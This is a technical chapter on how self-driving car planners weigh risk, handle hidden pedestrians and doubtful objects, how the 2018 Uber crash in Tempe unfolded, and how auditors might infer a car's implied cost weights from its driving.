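The equality principle can make a planner put one person in more danger without helping anyone else. Suppose a plan gives a pedestrian an expected harm of 40 units and the passenger none. The average, which the Bayes principle minimizes, is 20, and the difference, which the equality principle minimizes, is 40. If both principles have a weight of 1, the total is 60. A second plan gives both people an expected harm of 40 units, so its average is 40, its difference is zero and its total is 40. If the worst possible injury is the same in both plans, the planner chooses the second. A high enough weight on the Bayes principle would prevent this, so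 someone needs to choose the weights carefully even when a planner is built on ethical principles.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weights. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

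They then looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks under the ethical one. In the simulated crashes, however, the two planners did similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The test shows that the ethical planner can shift estimated risk away from pedestrians and cyclists, but gives little evidence that it prevents injuries to them.

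### Matching the method to the cost

A weighted sum suits factors that people willingly trade in small amounts, such as a few seconds' delay against slightly firmer braking. It also works well with rough estimates, because a small error in the estimated risk changes the planner's choice only when two plans have nearly equal totals, so the plan it picks is only slightly worse.

A cap on risk is more sensitive to changes in the risk estimates. Suppose the cap is 50 injuries per billion, and the planner raises all its risk estimates by 30% as the light fades. The estimate for 40 km/h rises from 40 to 52, so the car has to brake to 30 km/h, which adds the equivalent of about 7 seconds in time and discomfort. If the estimate for 40 km/h then hovers around 50, the car may keep switching between the two speeds. Hard limits work better for things the car can measure accurately and nearly always control,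 such as its own speed or whether it is on the road.

Ranked rules are most useful where duties conflict, as when a car must cross a solid line to give a fallen cyclist enough room. They also make it easier to tell which rule decided the car's action, which is hard with a sum of many terms. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook and leave the designer to add the risk measures and thresholds. But in the merge test, a threshold turned the three-second rule into a one-second rule, so a regulator who wants cars to keep a particular distance would have to set the threshold too.

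## Setting speed and braking when the car is unsure what is ahead

For the row of vans, the planner had an injury rate for every speed. On a real street, a car must estimate that rate with sensors that cannot detect whether someone is behind a van. Its speed therefore depends on how it handles uncertainty as well as on its weights. It has to decide how much to slow down for a pedestrian who may be hidden by a parked vehicle, and whether to brake for an object that its sensors report but that may not exist.

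### A crosswalk behind a parked vehicle

Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, simulated a two-lane road, modelled on one at Stanford University, where a large vehicle stands in front of a crosswalk and hides part of it. One controller steers the car around the vehicle, and another sets the speed. The speed controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when part of the situation is out of sight. It has these parts:

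- The state is the car's speed, its position along a 60 m path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. The car knows the first two, but the third may be hidden.
- The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state.
- The actions are eleven settings, from 0 to 100% of the desired speed.
- The observations are the number of map tiles the sensors cannot see and whether they detect a pedestrian.
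- The reward is 100 points for reaching the end of the path, minus 50 for moving while a pedestrian is crossing, and minus 5 for exceeding 6 m/s (22 km/h) while no pedestrian is in sight.

After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the car updates its belief $b$:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $T$ is the chance that the action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ is the chance of the observation if $s'$ is the true state. Suppose the car's belief includes a 10% chance that someone is on the crosswalk. The car moves forward until it can see 60% of the crosswalk, and detects nobody. If someone were there, the car would miss them 40% of the time, so the probability that someone is there falls to $0.04 / (0.04 + 0.9)$, or about 4%.

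The controller then picks the action $a$ with the highest value of $\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. As the probability of a pedestrian falls, faster settings score higher.

To keep the calculation manageable, Thornton assumed that the car would know the full state after its next step, and argued that this suits the problem because the car does not act to gather information. That is debatable, because drivers often edge forward past an obstacle to see more, and a controller built on this assumption would not move forward for that purpose.

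Thornton compared the controller with a simple rule that lowers the speed as more tiles are hidden. With a pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, the car that followed the rule slowed down, sped up again and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The car with the belief model slowed to about 2 m/s (7 km/h) and got stuck, because at that speed its steering controller planned too short a distance ahead to find a way around the parked vehicle. Thornton judged this car too conservative.

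The model's starting belief and penalties probably contributed. The belief starts out uniform, with even odds that someone is on the crosswalk, so moving at all carries an expected penalty of 25, five times the penalty for driving too fast past the hidden area. The penalty for not yielding is also the same per decision at every speed above zero, from a crawl to full speed.

### Turning values into reward terms

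Thornton, Lewis and colleagues tested a controller of this kind on an experimental car on a closed course (*Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2018). They chose its goals with value-sensitive design, in which designers list everyone a technology affects, ask what each of them values, look for conflicts, and turn the results into engineering specifications. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes two rounds of this process, each ending with a test on the car.

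For a crosswalk, the people affected are the car's occupants, pedestrians and the rest of the traffic. Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, give the reward from the thesis as a sum of four terms:

$$r = g_{\text{legality}} + g_{\text{safety}} + g_{\text{efficient}} + g_{\text{smooth}}$$

The legality and safety terms both reward stopping while a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. The efficiency term rewards speed when there is no pedestrian, and the smoothness term penalises abrupt changes in acceleration. Because the legality and safety weights add up, a designer who sets them separately may give stopping more weight than intended.

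Millar, Paz and colleagues turned the method into a four-hour workshop and tried it with 16 people from the car industry (*A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, 2020). Participants had to decide what a car should do 100 feet from a crosswalk, on a street with a 25 mph limit, when a pedestrian at the edge has a 20% chance of stepping out. In small groups, they listed stakeholders, wrote down the goals and values of three to five of them, and completed sentences of the form "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …". They then tried to remove a conflict, find a compromise or choose one side. For example, a footbridge would remove the conflict between a pedestrian and a passenger who both want to keep moving.

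The participants liked the workshop, and their lists of stakeholders grew well beyond the pedestrian and the occupant. But some complained that they had no logical way to decide which stakeholders to consider first. Similarly, a designer can use the method to see that smoothness belongs in the reward, but not to work out its weight, such as how many jolts are as bad as one failure to yield. The participants also guessed at the pedestrians' values, and one said of stakeholders that "if you can actually ask them, they might surprise you".

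### Waiting until the pedestrian moves

Kapania and colleagues proposed a controller that doesn't use a belief or a reward. It has four modes and drives at the speed limit until a pedestrian starts to cross. If the car will clear the crosswalk well before the pedestrian reaches its lane, it continues. Otherwise it brakes at 2 m/s² if that is enough to stop, brakes harder if it isn't, and speeds up if it can no longer stop in time.

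They compared this hybrid controller with the one from Thornton's thesis in 1,500 simulated crossings, half with each. Both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. Thornton's controller slowed even when the pedestrian was waiting for the car to pass, because its model allowed for the chance that the pedestrian would step out anyway. The hybrid controller kept moving in those cases and was faster overall. But Thornton's controller braked earlier and more gently when pedestrians left a gap of five or six seconds.

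The comparison covers only pedestrians the car can see, so it does not show how a controller that waits for movement would handle the hidden crosswalk. The simulated speed limit was also only 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). At 50 km/h, the same formulas would make the car speed up whenever a pedestrian stepped out with the car less than 11 m from its stopping point, which Kapania and colleagues place 5 m before the crosswalk. That works if the pedestrian walks steadily, but a running child could reach the car's lane before the car passes.

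The hybrid controller was also tested on a real car with a virtual pedestrian. In the hardest of the six trials, the car braked at 5 m/s² and overshot its stopping point by nearly 2.5 m because the brakes responded late, but this was within the 5 m margin.

### Weights and probabilities do the same work

Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018), in *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, describe a planner in which one weight sets how aggressively the car drives. The car turns left across traffic at a junction where buildings and other vehicles block its view. The planner fills the hidden stretches of road with thousands of imaginary vehicles, moves each one forward by 1.5 seconds, and adds up how many end up close to the car. It then picks the acceleration $a$ that minimises

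$$J_1(a) + \lambda J_2(a)$$

where $J_1$ is the danger from these vehicles and any visible ones, and $J_2$ is the gap between the car's speed and its desired speed of 10 m/s. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the car more cautious.

Yu and colleagues ran 2,000 random scenarios at each of 73 junctions copied from maps of Ann Arbor, Michigan. The median collision rate was 5.40% when the planner considered only visible vehicles, and 1.45% when it also considered imaginary ones with the same $\lambda$. Without the imaginary vehicles, the car often detected another vehicle late and braked at up to 8 m/s². Adding them made the car slow down on every approach, as if at a stop sign, and kept its braking mostly below 4 m/s². Both collision rates are far higher than on real roads, partly because the scenarios were deliberately hard and the other vehicles never reacted to the car.

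The value of $\lambda$, about 0.016, has meaning only within this planner. $J_1$ adds up the danger from imaginary vehicles, so doubling their number would double $J_1$, and $\lambda$ would also have to double to keep the car driving the same way.

A weighted sum multiplies each weight by a probability, so doubling the assumed chance of a hidden pedestrian has the same effect as doubling the weight on hitting one. In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019) tuned a planner for hidden pedestrians by varying the reward for keeping close to 50 km/h, the penalty for braking or accelerating, and the probability that a pedestrian would appear. A higher probability lowered the car's average speed and led to fewer collisions and emergency stops. If designers raise this probability until they like the car's driving, it no longer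 estimates how often people step out from behind parked cars. It then acts as extra weight on accidents, which someone who inspected only the reward would miss.

Schratter and colleagues tested the planner with and without a separate emergency brake, mostly in scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars:

| System | Collisions | Emergency stops | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
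| Emergency brake alone | 3 | 24 | 43.5 km/h |
| Planner alone | 0 | 0 | 30.2 km/h |
| Planner and emergency brake | 0 | 4 | 32.7 km/h |

Adding the emergency brake let the planner drive 2.5 km/h faster but led to four hard stops. The researchers had chosen the settings that gave the highest speed without a collision in these same scenarios, so the lack of collisions is weak evidence about safety on other streets.

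### Planning for the worst case

Some newer planners guarantee that the car can stop for anything that might be hidden, and use weights only to choose among the plans that meet this condition. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) simulates a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 50 km/h. Near the top, the car can see only 15 m ahead. With braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, it can stop within that distance only if it is going about 40 km/h or slower.

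Three versions of a self-driving car were compared on a road with a crest that could hide a stationary car. The first planned only for what its sensors could detect, and could not stop in time for a stationary car beyond the crest. The second added a safety filter, which overrode the plan when a hidden obstacle could make it unsafe. That car braked hard near the crest whether or not anything was there, then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The third planned for the most likely case, an empty road, but accepted only plans that kept a safe stop available. It slowed down early and smoothly, and never needed the filter.

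The guarantee assumes that hidden road users obey the traffic rules and that the sensors detect everything in view. It would also require very low speeds beside parked vans. The taxi from the earlier examples, with its half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s², could drive no faster than 10 km/h if it had to stop for a pedestrian who steps out 2 m ahead. A planner for city streets therefore needs either an estimate of how likely a hidden pedestrian is or a rule about which hidden pedestrians to ignore. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) uses the first approach, with a neural network that learns where hidden danger is high. It compares this with a method that turns the danger into a changing speed limit that the car must obey.

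Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, measured how much such caution slows a car. They inserted hidden road users into recorded traffic and searched 1,316 manoeuvres for a safe one. In 61 of the tests with pedestrians, the only safe manoeuvres they found began before the pedestrian came into view.

| Planner | Hit the pedestrian | Median distance in 4 s with no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to what it sees | 100% | 40.9 m |
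| The same, but drives slower | 11.6% | 23.9 m |
| The same, but imagines hidden hazards | 23.7% | 17.1 m |
| The 2023 planner with fifteen proposals | 83.8% | 41.1 m |

The 100% largely follows from how Ma and colleagues selected the tests. The low rates make the slower planners look better than they are, because a slow car sometimes arrives too late for the planned encounter. When they counted a test as a success only if the encounter took place on time and without a collision or other violation, the slower planner succeeded in 6.1% of tests and the one that planned for hypothetical hazards in 9.9%.

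Training can improve the trade-off between safety and speed. Ma and colleagues trained one copy of a neural network planner on recorded driving and another on a mixture of recordings and safe responses to hidden road users. In tests where the car still had time to react, the second copy hit the road user 23.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the first. When nobody was there, the second copy covered 58 m in eight seconds, compared with 71 m for the first. Collisions still fell from 77% to 42% in the tests where the second copy drove at least as far as the first, so slower driving does not explain the whole improvement. But across all the tests, the second copy hit other road users more often, in 4.6% of cases compared with 0.4%.

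### When to brake for a doubtful object

Now suppose the sensors report something in the taxi's lane that could be a person, or could be steam or a reflection. Let $p$ be the probability that it is a real obstacle. Braking for nothing (a false positive) costs $L_{FP}$, and failing to brake for a real obstacle (a false negative) costs $L_{FN}$. The expected cost of braking is $(1-p)L_{FP}$ and that of driving on is $p\,L_{FN}$, so the car should brake when

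$$p\,L_{FN} > (1-p)\,L_{FP}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L_{FP}}{L_{FP} + L_{FN}}$$

If missing an obstacle is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake when the chance of an obstacle is above 1%. In the workshop's example, the pedestrian has a 20% chance of stepping out, so the car should slow down if not slowing for a pedestrian who steps out is more than four times as bad as slowing for one who stays put.

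The weights from the row of vans, where a serious injury counts as 50 million seconds, give much lower thresholds. A needless emergency stop counts as about 15 seconds for lost time and discomfort. If it also has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone in a car behind, that adds 50 seconds. Hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h causes a serious injury about half the time, so it counts as 25 million seconds. Hitting an object that only damages the taxi counts as about 1.3 million seconds, using van Benthem's price of $7,700. If a lorry is following closely, the chance of injuring someone behind might be one in a thousand.

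| What the object might be | Brake above this probability, road behind clear | Brake above this probability, lorry close behind |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 1 in 385,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Something that only damages the taxi | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 27 |

The figures for injuries behind the taxi are invented, but they show how much the threshold can change with the traffic. A perception system is unlikely to distinguish a probability of 1 in 385,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, so a taxi that applied the first threshold literally would make emergency stops for almost any brief fluctuation in its sensor readings.

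The formula is too strict here because it assumes the car must brake hard now or never. A real car can look again a tenth of a second later. If the object is 30 m away, the taxi can wait about 0.7 seconds and still stop in time, so the only downside of waiting is a harder stop. If the object is 15 m away, waiting a tenth of a second raises the impact speed from 32 to 36 km/h and the risk of serious injury from about 19% to 24%. The car can also slow down gently while it looks. Gentle braking delays the trip by only a few seconds and rarely endangers anyone behind, so its threshold should be lower than the one for an emergency stop.

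Schratter and colleagues' emergency brake waits in this way, acting only if the estimated probability of a collision is above 50% and almost no time remains to brake. By itself, a 50% threshold would imply that a needless stop is as bad as hitting a pedestrian, but their planner has usually slowed the car before the emergency brake is needed.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Waiting to be sure is dangerous if the car has no time left. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and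 Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never settled on classifying her as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported that Uber had not programmed the software to react to jaywalkers.

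The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, it then began a deliberate one-second pause that Uber called "action suppression". Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

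*Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the car was going 40 mph (64 km/h) 1.2 seconds before the impact. If it had begun an emergency stop then, with the taxi's half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 43 km/h instead of about 63 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the lower speed reduces an average adult's risk of death from about a third to about 5%. The rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable therefore gave no weight to making the crash less severe.

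Even so, the car lost most of its time to brake before the pause began. Four seconds before the impact, it could have stopped by braking at about 2.5 m/s². No choice of weights would have helped then, because the software did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's path. It treated the probability of hitting her as zero, so the weighted harm was also zero, however large the weight.

The pause also relied on the safety driver to brake if the car didn't. The NTSB found that she was looking at her phone and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's management of safety. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car from two to one. That change made a missed hazard more dangerous, so Uber needed to justify the pause again.

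After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on and went back to having two people in each car. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

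### Signs of bad tuning

Phantom braking is hard braking for something that is not there. It can happen because the threshold for braking is too low or because the software overestimates how likely obstacles are. To tell which, engineers can collect all the objects to which the software gave, say, a 10% chance of being real. If about a tenth of them were real, the estimates are sound and the problem is in the weights used to set the threshold. Some needless braking is unavoidable. With a threshold of 1%, up to 99 of every 100 stops for objects just above it will be needless.

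A car that creeps past every parked vehicle, or gets stuck behind one as Thornton's did, may have too high an accident weight, overestimate the chance of hidden pedestrians, or plan for a worst case that almost never happens. Lowering the accident weight would correct the first problem. It would also speed up a car that overestimates hidden pedestrians, but would make that car less careful around pedestrians it can see. It would not speed up a car that must always be able to stop for the worst case, because that requirement applies whatever the weights are.

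Late, hard stops usually happen because the planner ignores what the car cannot see, as in Yu and colleagues' first version, or because a safety filter overrides a planner that does not account for the filter, as in Nyberg and colleagues' second version. Raising the accident weight has little effect if the planner assigns no probability to hidden road users. If the car alternates between hard braking and rapid acceleration on an empty road, the filter is the more likely cause.

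Phantom braking and late stops can lead to rear-end crashes because the driver behind has little warning. Kapania and colleagues programmed their car to speed up when it was too close to stop, partly to avoid being hit from behind. The driver who hits the car ahead is usually legally at fault, so a maker that counts only crashes where its own cars are at fault will miss most of these and set $L_{FP}$ too low.

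## Working out a car's weights from how it drives

An outsider can see how fast a robotaxi drives and when it brakes, but the maker may keep its cost function secret, and if the planner is a neural network, it may not have one. Suppose a city hires an auditor to find out how the taxi weighs pedestrians' safety against passengers' time. The auditor has to work backwards from the taxi's speed to look for its implied weights, which are the weights that would make that speed the best choice.

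Bontempi's Ethics2vec is a method for working out a car's weights from how it drives. At the best speed, a small change in speed increases one weighted harm by as much as it reduces the others. An auditor who knows how steeply each risk changes with speed can therefore learn something about the weights from the speed the car chooses. The method covers cars that only decide whether to brake and cars that pick a speed.

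### The weights behind a braking decision

The car gives each object ahead a score, and brakes if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. With a lower threshold it brakes for more of the real obstacles, but also for more reflections and plastic bags. Let $\text{TPR}$ be the share of real obstacles it brakes for and $\text{FPR}$ the share of harmless objects it brakes for. If a share $P_P$ of all objects are real obstacles and a share $P_N$ are harmless, the average cost is

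$$L(\tau) = L_{FP}\,\text{FPR}(\tau)\,P_N + L_{FN}\,\big(1-\text{TPR}(\tau)\big)\,P_P$$

where $L_{FP}$ is again the cost of braking for nothing and $L_{FN}$ the cost of failing to brake for a real obstacle. At the best threshold the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\frac{L_{FP}}{L_{FN}} = \frac{d\,\text{TPR}}{d\,\text{FPR}} \times \frac{P_P}{P_N}$$

The first factor on the right is the slope of the detection curve, which plots $\text{TPR}$ against $\text{FPR}$ as the threshold moves. (Statisticians call it the ROC curve.)

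Suppose 1% of the objects are real obstacles. The scores of real and harmless objects follow two bell curves of equal width, three standard deviations apart, and the threshold lies halfway between them. The car then brakes for 93.3% of real obstacles and 6.7% of harmless objects. On a plot of the first rate against the second, the slope at this threshold is 1. Harmless objects are 99 times as common as real obstacles, so this slope implies that missing an obstacle counts 99 times as much as a needless stop. If the maker raises the threshold a little, so that the car brakes for 90.3% of real obstacles and 4.5% of harmless objects, the slope becomes 1.82 and the implied weight falls from 99 to 54. A difference of three percentage points in the detection rate therefore nearly halves the weight. With 100 staged obstacles, the standard error of the detection rate is 2.5 points, so an auditor would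 need several hundred obstacles to tell the two cars apart by that rate.

Bontempi tested the formula on 20 simulated agents, each with the best threshold for a different ratio of costs. A simulated user collected a test set of inputs, actions and correct answers, used it to estimate the slope, and recovered the ratios. The test favoured the method, because every agent minimised the cost that the method assumes.

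The weights are harder to work out for a real car. It acts at one threshold, so its actions give only one point on the detection curve, which isn't enough to calculate the slope. The auditor needs the scores themselves or an assumption about their distribution. Bontempi assumes two normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ for real obstacles and $\sigma_0$ for harmless objects. But the printed formula for the slope leaves out a factor of $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$, so it is correct only if the two standard deviations are equal. If $\sigma_1$ is twice $\sigma_0$, the formula doubles the implied weight on a needless stop.

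The share of doubtful objects that are real obstacles matters as much as the slope. Suppose this share was 1% in the Arizona desert, where Bontempi's car trained, and is 10% in the centre of Naples, where it now drives. If the sensors work equally well in both places and the threshold stays the same, the slope is still 1. But the implied weight on missing an obstacle, relative to a needless stop, falls from 99 to 9, even though the car hasn't changed.

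### The weights behind a speed

For a car that picks a speed $u$, the method takes the slope of each risk at the speed the car chose and collects the slopes in a vector:

$$E(t) = \left[\frac{dr_1}{du},\; \ldots,\; \frac{dr_R}{du}\right]$$

If the car minimises the weighted sum of the risks over a trip, the weights $w_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_i w_i\,\frac{dr_i}{du} = 0$$

Suppose one more km/h raises a taxi's chance of an injury crash by one in a million and lowers its chance of arriving late by two percentage points. If those are the only two risks, and the taxi's speed is the best one under its weights, a crash must count as much as 20,000 late arrivals.

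Bontempi's simulated car has to cover 250 km in four hours, an average of 62.5 km/h. Each of ten control laws, ranging from aggressive to careful, sets the car's speed throughout the trip. The chance of an accident depends only on speed, while the chance of being late depends on the time and on how much longer the trip will probably take. Averaging the slopes of these two risks over the four hours places each law on a chart. The aggressive laws lie at one end, where a large rise in accident risk brings only a small drop in the risk of being late, and the careful laws lie at the other.

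This experiment is weaker evidence than the first. Unlike the 20 braking agents, the ten control laws did not come from known weights, so the results could not be checked against correct values. The order of the points also follows largely from the shape of the accident curve. Because the curve is steeper at higher speeds, a faster car gets a lower implied accident weight whatever its maker intended.

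### Checking the derivation

With two risks, the condition above rearranges to

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = -\,\frac{\sum_t dr_2/du}{\sum_t dr_1/du}$$

which is minus the ratio of the summed slopes. The paper instead prints the sum of the ratios:

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = -\sum_t \frac{dr_2/du}{dr_1/du}$$

If the slopes are the same in each of the four hours, the printed formula gives an answer four times too large. If an auditor logged an hour's drive ten times a second, the answer would be 36,000 times too large. Dividing by the number of steps corrects this only when the slopes are constant. Suppose a trip has two steps, the lateness slope is −100 in both, and the accident slope is 1 on an empty road and 100 on a busy street. The correct ratio is 200/101, or about 2. The printed formula gives 101, and dividing by two still leaves 50.5, because the empty road contributes 100 of the 101.

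The condition also treats the car's position as fixed when the speed changes. But a car that drives faster in the first hour is further along in the second, and so less likely to be late. Suppose the car drives at a steady 62.5 km/h and, at the start of each hour, estimates the time remaining by dividing the distance left by its speed. Driving 1 km/h faster throughout brings the estimated arrival forward by about 3.8 minutes at each of the four estimates, or 15.4 minutes in total. The method counts only 9.6 of those minutes because it ignores the extra distance already covered. If the chance of being late falls in proportion to the minutes saved, the implied accident weight is five eighths of its correct value.

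Adding up the chance of being late causes a related problem. The car risks a new accident every hour but arrives only once, and the sum counts that arrival four times, once for each hour. With half-hour steps, it would count the arrival eight times while the accident risk per step halved, so the implied accident weight would double. A better version would count lateness once, at the destination, and work out how speed at each moment affects the arrival time. It would also have a separate condition for each hour, because each hour's speed has to be the best one given the rest. On a uniform road, a car that varies its speed between 50 and 75 km/h for no reason would then fail the test. In the sum, its fast and slow hours can cancel out.

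These errors can be corrected. A harder problem is that one equation cannot determine the three independent ratios among four weights. A taxi that takes a bend at 36 km/h may have a high weight on discomfort and a low one on accidents, or the reverse. Observing more bends helps only if the risks change in different proportions from one bend to the next.

The condition also fails where the cost jumps, as it does at a speed limit. In the earlier example, where an hour is worth $20 and crashes cost 10 cents per kilometre at 50 km/h, the best speed was 50. Now suppose the speed limit is also 50 km/h and the taxi drives at it. The auditor can conclude only that crashes cost the taxi at most 10 cents per kilometre, because it would also drive at the limit with any lower figure, even one a tenth as large. Many self-driving cars spend much of their time at exactly the limit, and those stretches give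 only an upper bound on the accident weight.

### Small errors in speed, large errors in weight

The best-speed formula can be run backwards too. If the crash cost grows with the power $n$ of speed and an hour is worth $T$, a car that chooses speed $v$ implies a crash cost per kilometre, at the reference speed $v_0$, of

$$K = \frac{T}{n v_0}\left(\frac{v_0}{v}\right)^{n+1}$$

When $n$ is 4, the implied accident weight depends on the fifth power of speed. A car that drives 10% faster than another has an accident weight lower by a factor of $1.1^5$, or 1.61. The fifth root helped the designer by keeping the speed nearly steady when the weights were uncertain, but it makes an auditor's estimate less precise, because a 2% error in speed becomes an error of about 10% in the weight.

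The auditor can measure speed well, though. If a taxi's speed on a given stretch varies with a standard deviation of 2 km/h, the average of 25 passes has a standard error of 0.4 km/h, which is 0.8% of 50 km/h and makes the weight uncertain by about 4%. The crash curve is a bigger worry. These are the implied crash costs, in cents per kilometre at 50 km/h, for the exponents that the best-speed calculation compared:

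| Observed speed | Exponent 2 | Exponent 4 | Exponent 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | 27.4 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| 50 km/h | 20.0 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| 55 km/h | 15.0 | 6.2 | 3.9 |

If deaths were the only harm and occurred once every 161 million kilometres, the lowest figure would imply a value of about $6 million per life and the highest about $44 million. More passes would not narrow the range within a row, because that range comes from disagreement about the curve.

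If an auditor overestimates crash risk by some factor at every speed, they will underestimate the accident weight by the same factor, and vice versa. For example, if the taxi crashes half as often as a human driver at the same speed, an auditor who uses human crash rates will find half its true accident weight. In the Naples example, if crashes are ten times as frequent at every speed, a car that kept its weights and knew the risk would slow from 50 km/h to 31.5 km/h. A car that still drives at 50 km/h has an implied accident weight one tenth as large.

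Comparisons between cars are more reliable. If one taxi drives at 50 km/h where another drives at 45, the ratio of their accident weights depends only on the exponent, because the value of an hour and the overall crash rate cancel out. The faster taxi's weight is 59% of the other's with an exponent of 4, 73% with 2 and 50% with 5.5. The auditor can say with some confidence that the faster taxi's weight is lower, provided that both taxis see and brake equally well, because a taxi with better brakes can drive faster at the same weight.

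### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ethics2vec is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour instead of starting with one, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as a loop of two steps. In a typical version, the algorithm first works out how a car would drive with the current guess at the weights. It then compares that with how the real car drove and adjusts the guess, repeating both steps until the two match.

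Real drivers don't make the same choice every time, so the most common version predicts probabilities. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) gives the formula for a planner with a finite list of candidate plans. If plan $i$ has features $f_i$, such as its travel time and its risk, and the weights are $w$, the driver picks it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-w \cdot f_i}}{\sum_j e^{-w \cdot f_j}}$$

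In the model, the driver is more likely to pick a plan with a lower cost, but could pick any of them. The algorithm finds the weights that make the driver's actual choices as probable as possible. Scaling up all the weights by the same factor makes the modelled driver more predictable.

The row of parked vans from the comparison of planning methods shows how this works. With its original accident weight of 50 million seconds per serious injury, the lowest total cost was at 50 km/h. Treating one second of cost as one unit in the formula gives these predictions:

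| Speed past the vans | Original accident weight | Doubled accident weight |
|---|---|---|
| 55 km/h | 30% | 2% |
| 50 km/h | 61% | 26% |
| 40 km/h | 8% | 71% |
| 30 km/h | under 0.1% | 1% |

If the auditor records 100 passes, 60 at 50 km/h, 30 at 55 and 10 at 40, the original weight fits far better than the doubled one. Averaging the speeds would lose information about how often the car drove at each one.

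The method can predict people's choices on a large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%. But good predictions are not enough for an auditor who wants to know the weights themselves.

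*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the method on 47 people playing a driving game. Each person drove a car along a three-lane motorway and scored points at a rate that grew with the square of the speed, until the car crashed, ran out of fuel or had overtaken all the others. Every 0.2 seconds the player could speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. The standard version assumes that people plan ahead without limit. The new one assumes that they explicitly plan 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead, depending on the situation, and only roughly estimate what comes later.

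In traffic scenarios that neither version had trained on, the standard version's most likely action matched the player's 62.9% of the time, and the new version's matched 71.8% of the time. Both predicted less accurately than a network that copied the players without inferring a reward, which matched 79.4% of the time. A simple rule based on the time left before a collision also matched 79.4% of the time.

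The inferred rewards also depended on the method. The correlation between the two versions' rewards was 0.857 for the average player and only 0.54 for one player. Rerunning the same version from a different random start gave correlations of about 0.87 for the new version and 0.83 for the standard one. So some of the disagreement is noise in the fitting, which would remain even if everyone agreed on how far ahead people plan. This is discouraging for an auditor, because inferring rewards should be easier in a game with five actions and an explicit score than on a city street.

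*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) used more data for a harder task, predicting from drone recordings of German motorways when a driver would cut into a tight gap in the next lane. The models learned from 586,031 samples, and drivers stayed in their lane in 78.5% of them. The best models were right more than 75% of the time, but always predicting "stay" would have been too. For cut-ins, the highest precision was 51.0%, so about half of the predicted cut-ins happened. The highest recall was 49.0%, so the model predicted about half of the cut-ins that happened. An older physics-based model had a precision of 4.4%.

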